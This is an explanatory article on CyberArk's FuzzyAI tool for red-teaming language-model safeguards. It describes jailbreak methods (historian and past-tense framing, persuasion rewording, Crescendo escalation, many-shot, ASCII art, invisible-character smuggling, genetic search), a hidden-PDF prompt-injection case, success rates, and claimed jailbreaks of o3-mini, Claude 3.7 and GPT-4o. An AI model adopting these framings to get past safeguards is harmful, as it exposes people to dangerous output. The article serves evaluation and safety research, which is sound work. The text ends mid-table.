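# FuzzyAI: CyberArk's open-source tool for testing language model safeguards

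## What FuzzyAI is and how a test works

FuzzyAI is an open-source program for testing the safeguards of large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and generate text in response to written prompts. CyberArk Labs, the research arm of the security company CyberArk, released it in December 2024. A tester gives the program a request that a model ought to refuse. The program alters the request in ways that have bypassed refusals before and sends it to the model under test, called the target model. A component called the classifier then determines whether the response counts as a failure of the safeguards. This is a form of red teaming, which means attacking a system as an adversary would, but with its owner's consent.

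### Jailbreaks and the defences against them

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained or configured it to refuse. The attacker needs only the right wording, not a flaw in the software. In a related problem, prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in material the model reads, such as a document, that make it depart from its operator's or user's wishes. In *Jailbreaking Every LLM With One Simple Click*, Shimony and Dvash (2025), two of FuzzyAI's developers, describe a contract-review program that opens a PDF with a hidden instruction to approve everything. They trace such cases back to jailbreaks, but prompt injection can occur without a jailbreak, since approving a contract is not forbidden content. FuzzyAI mostly tests for jailbreaks.

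Developers have two main defences, alignment training and guardrails. Alignment training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and follow its developer's rules. Every company does this differently, so one model may answer a request that another refuses. A guardrail is a filter outside the model that checks prompts or responses. Shimony and Dvash estimate that each guardrail adds about a second to every query and requires extra computation. They also use "guardrails" loosely to mean alignment training as well as filters. The distinction matters for interpreting test results because a finished product's refusal may come from either defence, and the tester often cannot tell which.

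### Origins, ownership and upkeep

Eran Shimony said in CyberArk's podcast episode *AI Gone Rogue* (2025) that work on the tool began early in 2024 with some funding from the Israel Innovation Authority, a government agency. The team read hundreds of academic papers on jailbreaks, tried many of the methods and kept those that worked well. Shimony called this the hardest part of the job. Many results would not replicate, and when the team wrote to the researchers, some admitted that they could not reproduce their own findings and others never answered. He did not name the papers, so outsiders cannot check his complaint, but it explains why CyberArk wanted one framework for running all the methods on current models.

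CyberArk (2024) announced FuzzyAI's release on 11 December 2024, with "more than ten" attack techniques. The code is under the Apache licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. Palo Alto Networks (2026), a larger security company, completed its purchase of CyberArk on 11 February 2026. The purchase announcement covers CyberArk's identity-security products and contains nothing about FuzzyAI.

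Work on FuzzyAI appears to have continued after July 2025. CyberArk's list of its projects on GitHub, the site that hosts the code, shows an update on 30 November 2025. A July 2026 copy of the project's front page, or README, CyberArk's *FuzzyAI Fuzzer*, describes a small new option for the web interface that the July 2025 text lacked, and it carries no notice that the owner has archived the project. Ecosyste.ms' *FuzzyAI Fuzzer*, an entry in a software index, gives 13 July 2025 as the date of the last change, but the index last checked the code less than two hours after that change and could not have recorded anything later.

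So work continued after July 2025, and the project was still open a year later, but it is unclear how much work was done. The lists of attack methods and supported models are identical in the two copies. In July 2026, the newest OpenAI model listed was still o3, and the newest Anthropic model was Claude 3.5. The latest dated activity was before the takeover, so it is also unclear whether the new owner is putting any effort into the tool.

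### From fuzzing programs to fuzzing models

Fuzzing, which dates from 1990, is automated testing that feeds a program many generated or altered inputs to find those that make it fail. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual steps before adapting them to language models. The tester starts with a pool of inputs, called seeds. The fuzzer picks a seed, alters it (called mutation) and runs the program on the result. If the program crashes or executes code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds the new input to the pool to alter in later rounds. This feedback lets a good fuzzer find faults much faster than random typing would.

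A language model gives no such signals when its safeguards fail. It keeps running and returns fluent text, just as it does when they work. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLM-Fuzzer*, the later conference version of the same work, that the tester has only the response to go on. A person or a program must read it and judge whether its meaning is harmful. Mutation is also harder. Ordinary fuzzers scramble data more or less blindly, but scrambled English is usually nonsense, which is unlikely to jailbreak a model.

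Results also depend on chance, because a model may refuse a prompt on one run and give a forbidden answer on the next. If a prompt succeeds in 5 percent of independent attempts, a single attempt will probably make the model look safe, but twenty attempts will produce at least one jailbreak about 64 percent of the time. An attack success rate, the share of tests that the classifier counts as jailbreaks, therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the tester counted requests or single attempts.

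GPTFuzzer, built by Yu and colleagues, shows how feedback can work despite all this. Its seeds are 77 jailbreak templates that people had written and posted online, each with a blank where any question can be inserted. Every round has four steps.

1. The program chooses a template from the pool.
2. An auxiliary model, meaning a second model that helps with the attack, alters the template. It can write a new one in the same style, merge two templates, add text at the beginning, shorten the template or rephrase it.
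3. The program puts a question into the gap and sends the whole prompt to the target model.
4. A classifier scores the response. If it finds a jailbreak, the new template joins the pool; otherwise the program discards it.

The choice in the first step is where the feedback enters. One of the strategies that Yu and colleagues implemented gives each template the score

r + c × √(2 ln N / (n + 1))

where r is the template's average success so far, n the number of times the program has chosen it, N the total number of rounds and c a constant. The first term favours templates that have worked, and the second favours those that have had few chances. Take c = 1 and N = 100. A template with an average of 0.5 after 40 tries scores about 0.97, while one with an average of only 0.2 after 3 tries scores about 1.72, so the program tries the less familiar one next.

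Under this rule, an early success can focus the search too narrowly on one family of similar templates. To counter this, the paper's preferred strategy arranges templates in a family tree, with each altered version below its parent. It reduces the reward for successes far down a branch, and it sometimes stops at an older template instead of going on to the newest descendant.

### How much of FuzzyAI is fuzzing in this sense

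FuzzyAI does not include GPTFuzzer, and only a few of its methods search in a comparable way. Going by the descriptions in CyberArk's README, the closest are PAIR, in which one model repeatedly revises a prompt based on another's responses, and a genetic method, which modifies prompts over repeated rounds. Crescendo and ActorAttack use the target's responses differently, spreading the request over a conversation and moving it slightly closer to the forbidden subject with each turn. Best-of-n jailbreaking sends many variations of one request in the hope that one gets through, so it relies more on repetition than on learning. SI-Attack shuffles the text of a request, which can also produce many versions of it.

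The remaining methods each apply one fixed kind of change. Several reframe the request, using politeness, a thought experiment, a question about the past, academic research, or a persona without restrictions (the DAN method). ArtPrompt hides words in pictures made of characters, WordGame turns words into puzzles, and ASCII smuggling uses invisible characters. Many-shot jailbreaking puts invented dialogues before the request. The taxonomy method rewrites the request using persuasion techniques, and the "hallucinations" method relies on text that the model itself generates.

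Shimony said on CyberArk's podcast that the tool mutates a refused prompt until it finds a way through. That is a fair description of PAIR, but methods that apply a fixed change don't use the refusal, and the program moves on to the next method in the list. Much of FuzzyAI's catalogue is therefore closer to a standard battery of tests than to a fuzzer like AFL, the program that inspired GPTFuzzer. Such a battery is useful because it takes few resources to run and a tester can repeat it exactly after changing the model.

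### The four components

Shimony divides the tool into attack methods, models, classifiers and mutators. The attack methods are the changes just described. The "models" component connects the program to whatever it is testing, so a method written once will run against any supported target. Users can add their own attack methods and models.

FuzzyAI has several classifiers for determining whether a response counts as a jailbreak. One checks whether the response is harmful. Another computes the cosine similarity of two texts by converting each into a list of numbers and measuring the angle between them, with a smaller angle meaning more similar texts. CyberArk warns in the README that not every classifier works with every attack. FuzzyAI's attack methods pass responses to the classifier one at a time, so a classifier that compares two responses has nothing to compare.

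In their walkthrough, Shimony and Dvash pick the harmfulness classifier and write that "the choice is not critical". The choice must be critical in a large test where nobody reads the answers, though it may not be in a demonstration, where a person reads the answer anyway. Yu and colleagues labelled 1,540 ChatGPT responses by hand, then had five automatic judges score them. They counted a response as a jailbreak if it gave the forbidden content, with or without a warning, and as a refusal if the model played its assigned role but withheld the content.

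| Judge | Agreement with human labels | Share of real jailbreaks it caught | Time for all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for stock refusal phrases | 71% | 34% | under 1 second |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 68% | 13% | 4 min 21 s |
| ChatGPT | 88% | 88% | 9 min 15 s |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 92% | 1 h 27 min |
| Small model trained for the task | 96% | 94% | 37 seconds |

The published error rates imply that human labelers marked about 35 percent of the responses as jailbreaks. They also imply that the moderation service would have flagged roughly 7 percent, and GPT-4 roughly 38 percent, of the same responses from the same target model. The small model's lead should be treated with some caution because its training data came from the same templates and target model, though from different questions. All five judges date from 2023, and current models may well do better, but an attack success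 rate should still be reported with the name of the classifier used.

Mutators, the last of Shimony's components, modify prompts so that they look less like malicious input. He finds them "especially interesting" because developers could also use them for defence. A mutator placed in front of a model could turn a harmful request into a harmless one for the model to answer, whereas a guardrail would block the request outright. Shimony gave no measurements for this idea. Its value would depend on how often the rewriting spoils legitimate questions and whether the mutator detects harmful requests that attackers have already disguised.

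### One request from input to report

The tester enters a request that the target model ought to refuse, and chooses the target model, an attack method and a classifier. Some methods need an auxiliary model, which the tester also chooses.

The method determines how R is changed, if at all. The default setting sends R unaltered, which provides a baseline. If the target model answers plain R, a later success with a disguised R is little evidence that the disguise worked. A method that only adds set phrases needs no auxiliary language model, but the taxonomy method uses one to reword R persuasively. In PAIR, the auxiliary model rewrites R repeatedly, each time working from the target's last response.

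FuzzyAI sends the altered request to the target model and collects the response, up to a length limit that the tester can raise. It then passes the response to the classifier, which may also be a language model. A verdict can therefore depend on three models (the auxiliary model, the target and the classifier), and changing any of them can change the result. In one of the README's examples, the same OpenAI model serves as both auxiliary model and classifier.

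The report contains the raw response, the classifier's verdict and details of the attack, including the altered wording of R. FuzzyAI can store all this in a local database. Keeping the raw response is important, given the error rates above, because it lets a person check the verdicts.

### What the tool can test

Ecosyste.ms' copy of the README lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Azure, Amazon's Bedrock, AI21 and DeepSeek as supported services. FuzzyAI also works with models from Hugging Face, a site for sharing them, and with Ollama, a program that runs models on the tester's own computer. According to an early copy of the README, *FuzzyAI Fuzzer*, the program returns an error for any model not on its list until the user adds the model's name to the code. Because the list has not been updated, users regularly have to make this small edit.

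FuzzyAI can also test a company's own application through its REST API (the usual way for programs to exchange requests over the web). The tester supplies a sample of the request the application expects and the address to send it to. For a business, this is probably the most relevant test because it covers the whole product, including its instructions and guardrails, rather than the model alone.

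For larger tests, the program reads requests from a file, one per line, and can run several processes in parallel. Shimony and Dvash suggest adding these batch tests to the automatic checks that developers run before releasing software. The early release included files of harmful requests, some deliberately ungrammatical because that seemed to work better. It also included files of ordinary requests for checking whether a classifier raises false alarms.

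Instead of typing commands, users can make the same choices screen by screen in a web interface, which CyberArk still labels experimental. All the attacks are text only. Some of the published methods also have versions for images or sound, but for SI-Attack, for example, CyberArk implemented only the text half. A good result from FuzzyAI therefore doesn't show how a model will respond to images or recordings.

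## The attack methods it includes and what their studies measured

Most of FuzzyAI's attack methods come from papers published between 2023 and early 2025, and they exploit a few recurring weaknesses in alignment training. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024), which introduced one of the methods, cites an earlier analysis that traces jailbreaks to two causes. The first is that safety training covers fewer kinds of input than a model can read, so a request in an unusual form may get through. The second is that models learn both to be helpful and to refuse, and an attacker can word a request so that the two aims conflict.

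Most of the original experiments used AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests, usually a subset of fifty with near-duplicates removed. In a set of fifty, each request changes the success rate by two percentage points, so small differences mean little. The target models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the success rates are out of date.

### Disguised text

ArtPrompt replaces the word most likely to trigger a refusal with a picture made of characters. In *ArtPrompt*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) first tested whether models could read such pictures. GPT-4 did best, but it recognised only about 25 percent of single letters and digits and 3 percent of longer strings. However, a model can often guess the hidden word from the rest of the sentence and so answer the request. The researchers blame safety training that covers the meaning of words but not what their arrangement on the page can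 convey.

The ArtPrompt paper tested its ASCII-art attack on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a small Llama 2 model, using fifty AdvBench requests. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. With a free choice of fonts, the attack succeeded 52 percent of the time on average, ranging from 20 percent on Llama 2 to 78 percent on GPT-3.5. The average was 36 percent with the single best font and 1 percent for plain requests. The models failed to refuse 84 percent of the time, so counting every non-refusal as a success would have given a much higher rate.

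Jiang and colleagues also tested three defences. A filter for improbable-looking text barely lowered the attack's average success rate, to 50 percent, and breaking words into unusual pieces did not change it. Paraphrasing the prompt lowered the average to 39 percent, mostly because Claude's rate fell from 52 to 8 percent, while the rates for GPT-4 and Llama 2 rose slightly. The researchers also trained GPT-3.5 to read the pictures. Its accuracy rose from 10 to 72 percent, but the share of responses with the top harm score fell only from 72 to 64 percent. This is a weak test of their explanation, because the training taught the model to read the pictures but did not teach it to refuse what it read.

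The original WordGame study reported a 96.4 percent success rate on GPT-4 for its word puzzles. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to rebuild thirty published attacks and got 95.7 percent for WordGame. SI-Attack takes a similar approach, using shuffled text that a model may understand even though its safeguards fail to recognise it as harmful.

ASCII smuggling hides instructions in invisible characters. It mainly tests for prompt injection, because a user could pass on the instructions without knowing it. CyberArk's README cites a blog post for this method and gives no success rate.

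### Persuasion and framing

Taxonomy-based paraphrasing keeps the request readable and adds a reason to comply. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected forty persuasion techniques from social science, including logical appeals, expert endorsement and false promises, and trained a model to rewrite harmful requests using any of them. Their first experiment turned 42 requests into 33,600 persuasive versions and tested them on GPT-3.5, which had refused all 42 in plain form. Logical appeals and references to authority were among the most effective techniques, and threats generally did worse.

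The paper's best-known figures come from a second experiment with fifty AdvBench requests. The program went through all forty techniques up to ten times, stopping when GPT-4 gave a response the top harm score. This succeeded for 92 percent of requests on Llama 2 and GPT-4 and 94 percent on GPT-3.5. Each request had up to 400 chances, so these rates are a poor guide to how well a single persuasive prompt works. Claude 1 and Claude 2 answered none of the requests in three rounds. Zeng and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's use of AI feedback in training is the reason, but they did not test this.

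Zeng and colleagues tested seven existing defences and found that rewording the prompt and breaking its words into unusual pieces worked best overall. Rewording lowered the attack's success rate to 34 percent on Llama 2 but only to 60 percent on GPT-4. Four other defences, which make random changes to a prompt and compare the responses, each cut the rate by no more than 18 percentage points. Persuasive prompts are ordinary, fluent English, so there is little for a filter to detect. Zeng and colleagues also designed three defences against persuasion and found that these helped against other attacks too.

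Zeng and colleagues suggest that persuasion works on language models because they learn it from training text full of people persuading one another, and *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) gives much the same explanation. The evidence offered is weak: the word "persuasion" occurs more than 1.5 million times in one widely used collection of training text. A proper test would compare models trained with and without such material.

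A recent retest, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), produced much less certain results. It used five persuasion techniques on three small open models (Llama 2, Vicuna and the newer Qwen3). Across 150 combinations of request and model, a judge built on a larger Qwen3 model counted 52.7 percent as jailbreaks, while a classifier trained on human preferences counted 6.7 percent. The researchers had no human labels for the responses, so they could not tell which judge was more accurate.

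Later researchers have moved on to persuasion over several turns. *PsychJail* (2026) calls the earlier persuasion prompts static templates and presents a model that learns which technique to use next as a conversation develops. FuzzyAI's README cites only the 2024 paper for the taxonomy method.

CyberArk developed its own framing method, "Back to the Past", which adds a profession and turns the request into a question about history. Shimony said on CyberArk's podcast that models treat the result as a historical question instead of a request for instructions. The README cites no study for this method, but in 2024 Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion reported an 88 percent success rate on GPT-4o for a closely related attack that puts requests in the past tense. Fang and colleagues got 83.9 percent when they rebuilt it. That attack tries many rewordings of each request, while CyberArk's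 makes one fixed change, so CyberArk's would probably succeed less often.

The README cites no study for the politeness and thought-experiment methods either. The DAN persona is well known, and Russinovich and colleagues point out that input filters can block prompts of this kind once people have discovered them.

### Long and escalating conversations

Crescendo, which Russinovich and colleagues developed at Microsoft, begins with a harmless question about the subject. It then moves towards the forbidden content in small steps, referring back to the model's replies. The user never has to state the whole request, so a guardrail that checks only the user's messages has little to detect. The researchers say the method works because models tend to continue the pattern of a conversation and give particular weight to recent text, including their own.

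The researchers tested this on Llama 2 with a mild task, writing a paragraph that contained a swear word. After the full sequence of three messages, the estimated chance that the model would comply was 99.9 percent. Without the first message, it was 17.3 percent. When the last message named the word instead of referring back to it, the chance fell below 1 percent. The researchers inferred compliance from how the model was likely to begin its reply, so these percentages don't measure the quality of the full reply.

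The team automated the attack for the main experiment. GPT-4 wrote the messages and judged the responses, and a second GPT-4 check corrected faulty verdicts. In some of these, the first check found that the model had done the task but did not count it as a success because the content broke safety rules. The team ran each of fifty AdvBench requests ten times and did the same with several rival methods, two of which are also in FuzzyAI.

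| Method | GPT-4: successful runs | GPT-4: requests with at least one success | Gemini Pro: successful runs | Gemini Pro: requests with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% | 98% | 82.6% | 100% |
| PAIR | 40.0% | 76% | 33.0% | 80% |
| Many-shot | 37.0% | 86% | 35.4% | 88% |

On GPT-4, PAIR ranks above many-shot when successful runs are counted but below it when requests are counted. The paper's abstract gives Crescendo's advantage on GPT-4 as 29 to 61 percent. These figures match the gaps between Crescendo's success rate and its rivals' rates, divided by Crescendo's rate. Crescendo led PAIR, the best of its rivals, by 16 percentage points.

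The team also tested two defences that wrap every user message in a reminder to put safety first. On GPT-4, these reduced success on the hardest of fifteen tasks but had little effect on others, such as political misinformation. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 54.2 percent of the time against a model with a later defence called circuit breakers, a kind of training that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. Earlier researchers had found an average success rate of 3.8 percent for single-message attacks. The gap is very large, although the two figures come from different experiments and the automated judge did not always apply the researchers' definition of success.

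Many-shot jailbreaking fills a single prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, exploiting the same tendency to continue a pattern. The weakness grew as developers built models that accept longer prompts. A short version may not be enough. Nguyen and colleagues tried a related attack with twenty exchanges and, using Qwen3 as the judge, counted successes for 44 percent of requests on Vicuna, 2 percent on Qwen3 and none on Llama 2.

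ActorAttack is closer to Crescendo. It maps out "actors" connected with the harmful subject and uses them to lead the conversation there indirectly.

### Search and repetition

The genetic method looks for text that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models* (Lapid, Langberg and Sipper, 2023) used only the target model's responses to search for one string that would work for many requests.

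The search imitates evolution. It starts with a population of random strings and scores each one's fitness by how close the model's responses are in meaning to a compliant opening. It favours the fitter strings as parents, joins part of one parent to part of another (recombination), and replaces pieces at random (mutation). It also carries the best strings unchanged into the next generation to preserve progress. Safety training cannot cover every meaningless string, and a search with enough attempts can find one that the training missed.

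The researchers used 70 percent of the AdvBench requests for the search and the rest for the final test. Each search run took 50,000 to 150,000 queries. Average success on the test requests was 94 to 96 percent for Vicuna and 98 to 99 percent for Llama 2, both small open models.

These are among the highest rates for any method in FuzzyAI, but they rest on a weak measure. A response counted as a success if it began with a set phrase of agreement and contained none of a few stock refusals. The researchers had told the models to begin with that phrase if they knew the answer, so a model could pass by following that instruction without giving any harmful content. One response the paper prints as a success turns into advice on garden pests. By this measure, Llama 2 complied with 16.3 percent of requests without any attack, whereas Jiang and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both found 0 percent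 for plain requests. Lapid and colleagues tested no defences, but noted that a filter might detect the nonsense strings.

PAIR searches with readable prompts instead, which takes far fewer queries than breeding random strings.

Best-of-n jailbreaking relies on the model's sensitivity to small changes in a request, but some of its success may come from repetition alone. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of fifty unaltered requests 100 times at an ordinary randomness setting. Half the requests produced at least one jailbreak according to their Qwen3 judge. A check for refusal phrases counted all fifty as successful, partly because it included responses that were incoherent or off topic. A fair test of best-of-n would therefore send the unaltered request as many times as the altered ones.

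### Results on newer models

Fang and colleagues ran their thirty rebuilt attacks on ten models, using the same AdvBench requests and the same judge, GPT-4o. The average success rate was 78.8 percent on GPT-3.5 and 74.5 percent on GPT-4o, but 29.5 percent on GPT-5.1 and 9.1 percent on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. Newer models are not always safer, though, since the average was 71.4 percent on Qwen3-14B, also from 2025.

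Only two of FuzzyAI's methods, PAIR and WordGame, were among the thirty attacks tested. On GPT-5.1, attacks that hide the request, as WordGame does, had an average success rate of 26.0 percent, compared with 26.8 percent for attacks that adapt to the target's responses, as PAIR does. These averages are a poor guide to how well either method works, because individual attacks varied so much. Six attacks, including a close relative of PAIR, never worked, while one worked 94 percent of the time.

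That most successful attack dates from October 2025, and FuzzyAI's list of methods did not change between July 2025 and July 2026. A newer model could therefore resist every attack in FuzzyAI and still be easy to jailbreak. GPT-5.1 has since been superseded, so these results are somewhat dated too.

### Why published rates are hard to reproduce

Shimony's complaint that many published attacks would not replicate is plausible, given how researchers report their work. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 peer-reviewed papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024, about half of them on the security or safety of the models themselves. Every paper had at least one of nine methodological problems. The most common, in 73.6 percent of papers, was not identifying the exact model version used.

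Attack success can vary greatly between versions of the same model. Evertz and colleagues ran a set of attacks designed to make models reveal a secret. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed it in 4.6 percent of attempts, and a slightly later version did so in 16.1 percent. Results also differed between compressed copies of open models. Llama 3.1, run through Ollama as in one of the README's examples, failed in 32 percent of attempts when heavily compressed and 10 percent when lightly compressed.

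The review shows why a replication might fail, but it does not include any attempt to repeat the 72 papers' experiments. Fang and colleagues repeated published experiments, and their results look much better than Shimony's account suggests. Their rebuilt attacks came within 0.3 points of the published rates on average, though high and low results partly cancel out in that figure. The typical gap in either direction was 5.7 points, and only two attacks fell more than 10 points short.

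The procedure favoured agreement with the published rates, however. The researchers gave an attack an extra round of repairs if it fell well short of its published rate, but not if it overshot. They also matched the original models and judges as closely as they could, and they had the inventors' code for 22 of the thirty attacks. In a separate test on five attacks, the average success rate was 66.5 percent when the agents worked from the paper alone and 86.3 percent when they also had the code. For one attack, having the code raised the rate by almost 49 percentage points.

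So Shimony may well be right about his team's experience, since it was working in 2024 and may often have had no code. Russinovich and colleagues, for example, found no published code for many-shot jailbreaking, and the original researchers had used a private model to write the invented exchanges. The public model suggested as a substitute did not produce usable ones, so Russinovich's team took examples from GPTFuzzer's data and used fewer than the original study had. If Shimony means that most published jailbreaks never worked, Fang and colleagues' results count against that claim.

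Even when an attack does work, its success rate depends heavily on the set-up. Several teams have run PAIR on GPT-4 with AdvBench requests:

| Source of the result | What counted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Responses with the top harm score | 30% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | Successful runs, ten per request | 40% |
| Zeng and colleagues | Requests with a top-scoring response, after forty parallel searches | 54% |
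| PAIR's inventors, as cited by Fang and colleagues | Jailbreaks according to GPT-4 | 62% |
| Fang and colleagues | The same, with a rebuilt attack | 64% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | Requests with at least one success in ten runs | 76% |

FuzzyAI's versions also differ from the published methods because its developers rewrote them to fit one framework. The clearest case is SI-Attack. FuzzyAI includes only the text half, so published results that depend on images don't apply to FuzzyAI's version. In the README's ArtPrompt example, the tester supplies the list of words to hide, whereas Jiang and colleagues' method tries the words of the request in turn. If the list omits the word that triggers the refusal, the attack may fail for that reason alone.

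The taxonomy method's results depend on which model rewrites the requests. Zeng and colleagues trained a model for this because ordinary ones often refused to reword harmful requests. They published the list of techniques but not the jailbreak prompts. FuzzyAI uses whatever auxiliary model the tester chooses, so a low success rate could mean that the target has good safeguards, or that the auxiliary model wrote poor prompts or refused to write them. To tell which, the tester has to read the altered requests in FuzzyAI's report as well as the responses.

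## What CyberArk reported and what it shows

CyberArk's public claims about FuzzyAI run from the tool's release in December 2024 to a blog post in April 2025. Neither CyberArk nor the journalists who covered the claims gave a success rate or number of attempts for any of the jailbreaks.

| Date | What CyberArk says it jailbroke | Who or what wrote the successful prompt | Evidence shown |
|---|---|---|---|
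| December 2024 | "Every major tested AI model", none named | Credited to FuzzyAI | None |
| February 2025 | Every model tested, "at least at some point in time" | Not stated | None |
| February 2025 | OpenAI's o3-mini | Apparently Shimony himself | Screenshots |
| February and March 2025 | Anthropic's Claude 3.7 | Credited to FuzzyAI | A LinkedIn post |
| April 2025 | GPT-4o | FuzzyAI | Screenshots and a recorded demonstration |
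| April 2025 | Claude 3.7 | FuzzyAI, then a person pasting in a similar prompt | Screenshots |

### The claim about every major model

CyberArk did not define "major" in its release announcement. It listed several kinds of failure that FuzzyAI can expose, from harmful answers to leaks of a product's hidden instructions, but did not specify which counted as a jailbreak. A day later, Channel Insider's *CyberArk Launches FuzzyAI to Test AI Models for Security Risks* (2024) repeated the claim without the word "major", which made it broader.

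Shimony narrowed the claim on CyberArk's podcast in February 2025. The host had read that the team had jailbroken 20 of the most widely used models. Shimony did not repeat that number, but said that every model they tested had failed at some point, though this didn't make them all easy to exploit today. He explained that developers often block a technique once it becomes well known, but new ones keep appearing. Microsoft, he said, can close a particular hole in Windows for good. In March, Channel Insider's *CyberArk Jailbreaks Claude 3.7, Shows AI Security Challenge* (2025) left out this qualification and credited Shimony with the view that the tool could so far jailbreak every model it was tried on.

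A very resistant model will probably fail if the tester tries often enough. Suppose, for illustration, that each independent attempt succeeds 1 percent of the time. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is then about 63 percent (1 minus 0.99 to the power of 100), and with 1,000 attempts a success is almost certain. Applying fifteen attack methods to seventy requests would make 1,050 attempts, so a team that did this to twenty such models could expect to jailbreak all of them.

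Real attempts are not independent, so an attacker's chance of success can be higher or lower than the formula predicts. An average of 1 percent could mean that a model always answers one request in a hundred and never answers the others, in which case repeating a refused request never works. But an attacker who learns from each refusal will succeed more often than predicted.

### The o3-mini case

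OpenAI released o3-mini at the end of January 2025. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the new method used to train it. Earlier models had to infer the safety rules from labelled examples and answer immediately. The new method teaches a model the text of the rules and trains it to reason about them before answering.

Less than a week after o3-mini's release, Shimony got the model to explain how to attack a Windows process that manages passwords, as Nelson reported in *Researcher Outsmarts, Jailbreaks OpenAI's New o3-mini*. Shimony posed as a historian looking for educational material, an approach similar to CyberArk's "Back to the Past" method. Nelson says Shimony worded the prompt himself, and mentions FuzzyAI only as the tool he had used to examine popular models in general. The case is therefore better evidence for the historian framing than for FuzzyAI. Shimony had expected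 to fail and told Nelson that "eventually it did work", which suggests that some earlier attempts failed.

An OpenAI spokesperson accepted that this may have been a successful jailbreak but questioned its importance, saying the output was pseudocode (an outline of a program that will not run as written). The spokesperson also said that the output was not new and that similar information was available on the open web.

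All three points are about how much harm the answer could do. If OpenAI trained the model to refuse such requests, its safeguards failed whether or not the code would run. Still, the answer's usefulness matters when people compare attacks. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) found that unhelpful answers were a common reason jailbreak attempts failed. The disguise often added so much irrelevant material that the model answered the harmful part only briefly or vaguely.

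OpenAI (2025) had published its own jailbreak tests in the o3-mini system card, the safety report released with the model. A score of 1 means the automatic grader found no unsafe responses.

| Test | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks found in real ChatGPT use | 1 | 1 |
| Publicly known jailbreaks applied to standard forbidden requests | 1 | 1 |
| Jailbreaks collected from human testers | 0.97 | 0.97 |
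| StrongReject, an academic test, counting only the most effective tenth of techniques for each request | 0.37 | 0.73 |

OpenAI also let outsiders attack a nearly finished version of o3-mini in a public competition. Their attacks succeeded 3.6 percent of the time on average, compared with 4.0 percent for GPT-4o. An attack counted only if the response triggered OpenAI's moderation service and a second classifier found harmful content or complete, usable instructions, so Shimony's pseudocode might not have qualified. Requiring both probably lowered the rate, since an earlier version of the moderation service missed most real jailbreaks in the comparison by Yu and colleagues.

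Shimony's success is compatible with all these figures. OpenAI averaged over many prompts, most of which failed. Shimony needed only one that worked, and he reported only that one. The StrongReject score already showed that the best known techniques succeeded fairly often. His result shows that o3-mini could be jailbroken, which OpenAI had not denied.

Shimony told Nelson that o3 was "a bit more robust" than GPT-4, because most of the classic attacks no longer worked. The StrongReject scores support this, though the competition shows hardly any difference. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* later gave StrongReject scores of 0.97 for o3 and 0.96 for o4-mini, but it labels the measure differently, so part of the apparent improvement may come from a change in scoring.

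### Claude 3.7, jailbroken and unbeaten

Shimony announced the Claude 3.7 jailbreak on LinkedIn on 26 February 2025, within days of the model's release. According to Channel Insider, he used FuzzyAI to get malicious code from the model, and needed less time than he had for Claude 3.5. He concluded that some companies put usability ahead of public safety.

This one quick success is weak evidence that Claude had become less safe, because Shimony already knew what had worked on the previous version and may also have been lucky. A fair comparison would require running the same attacks on both models, with the same number of attempts.

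The day Channel Insider's story appeared, *Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most secure model yet* (Lazzaro, 2025) reported an audit with the opposite result. Holistic AI, a British testing company, sent Claude 3.7 Sonnet 37 jailbreak prompts, including DAN, and the model resisted all of them. OpenAI's o1 also resisted all 37, while DeepSeek R1 resisted 12 and Grok-3 only one. Claude gave no unsafe answers to 200 further prompts on sensitive topics and known challenges.

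Both results can be right, because Holistic AI tested known exploits, which developers have had time to train against, while Shimony was looking for anything that worked. The audit was also small. A model that fails 1 percent of independent attempts would get through 37 without a failure about 69 percent of the time. But the audit does show a clear difference between Claude and Grok-3, which a single jailbreak of each could not have shown.

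### The April 2025 demonstrations

In their April blog post, *Jailbreaking Every LLM With One Simple Click*, Shimony and Dvash demonstrated the tool on a few models. They first ran the taxonomy method on a small Llama model and warned that it might not fully work on the newest ones. For GPT-4o they chose a method that "often works well", asked for instructions for making a weapon, and got an answer.

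CyberArk's researchers then asked Claude 3.7 for a program that encrypts a user's files, as ransomware does. FuzzyAI produced a jailbreak, but they wanted code they could use, so they pasted a similar prompt into Claude's own interface by hand. This also worked, and it was more realistic because the public uses that interface, but a person entered the prompt instead of FuzzyAI. The researchers do not report running the code.

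The post also describes a batch test of GPT-4o, but the command printed below the description targets the small Llama model. A screenshot shows several successes, but the text gives no total or success rate.

Shimony and Dvash also don't report sending the plain requests to GPT-4o or Claude first, so there is no baseline. This matters most for the encryption program, because ordinary security software also encrypts files and a model might write such code even when asked plainly. Nguyen and colleagues want researchers to make an equal number of attempts with the unaltered request, keep every prompt and response in order, including failed calls, and state their rule for stopping.

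A person could read the answers in these demonstrations, but the result for a large batch depends on the classifier. Its mistakes matter most when the target model is hard to jailbreak. In another illustrative case, 50 of 1,000 responses are truly harmful, and the classifier catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest.

| | Responses | Flagged as jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
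| Harmful | 50 | 45 |
| Harmless | 950 | 95 |
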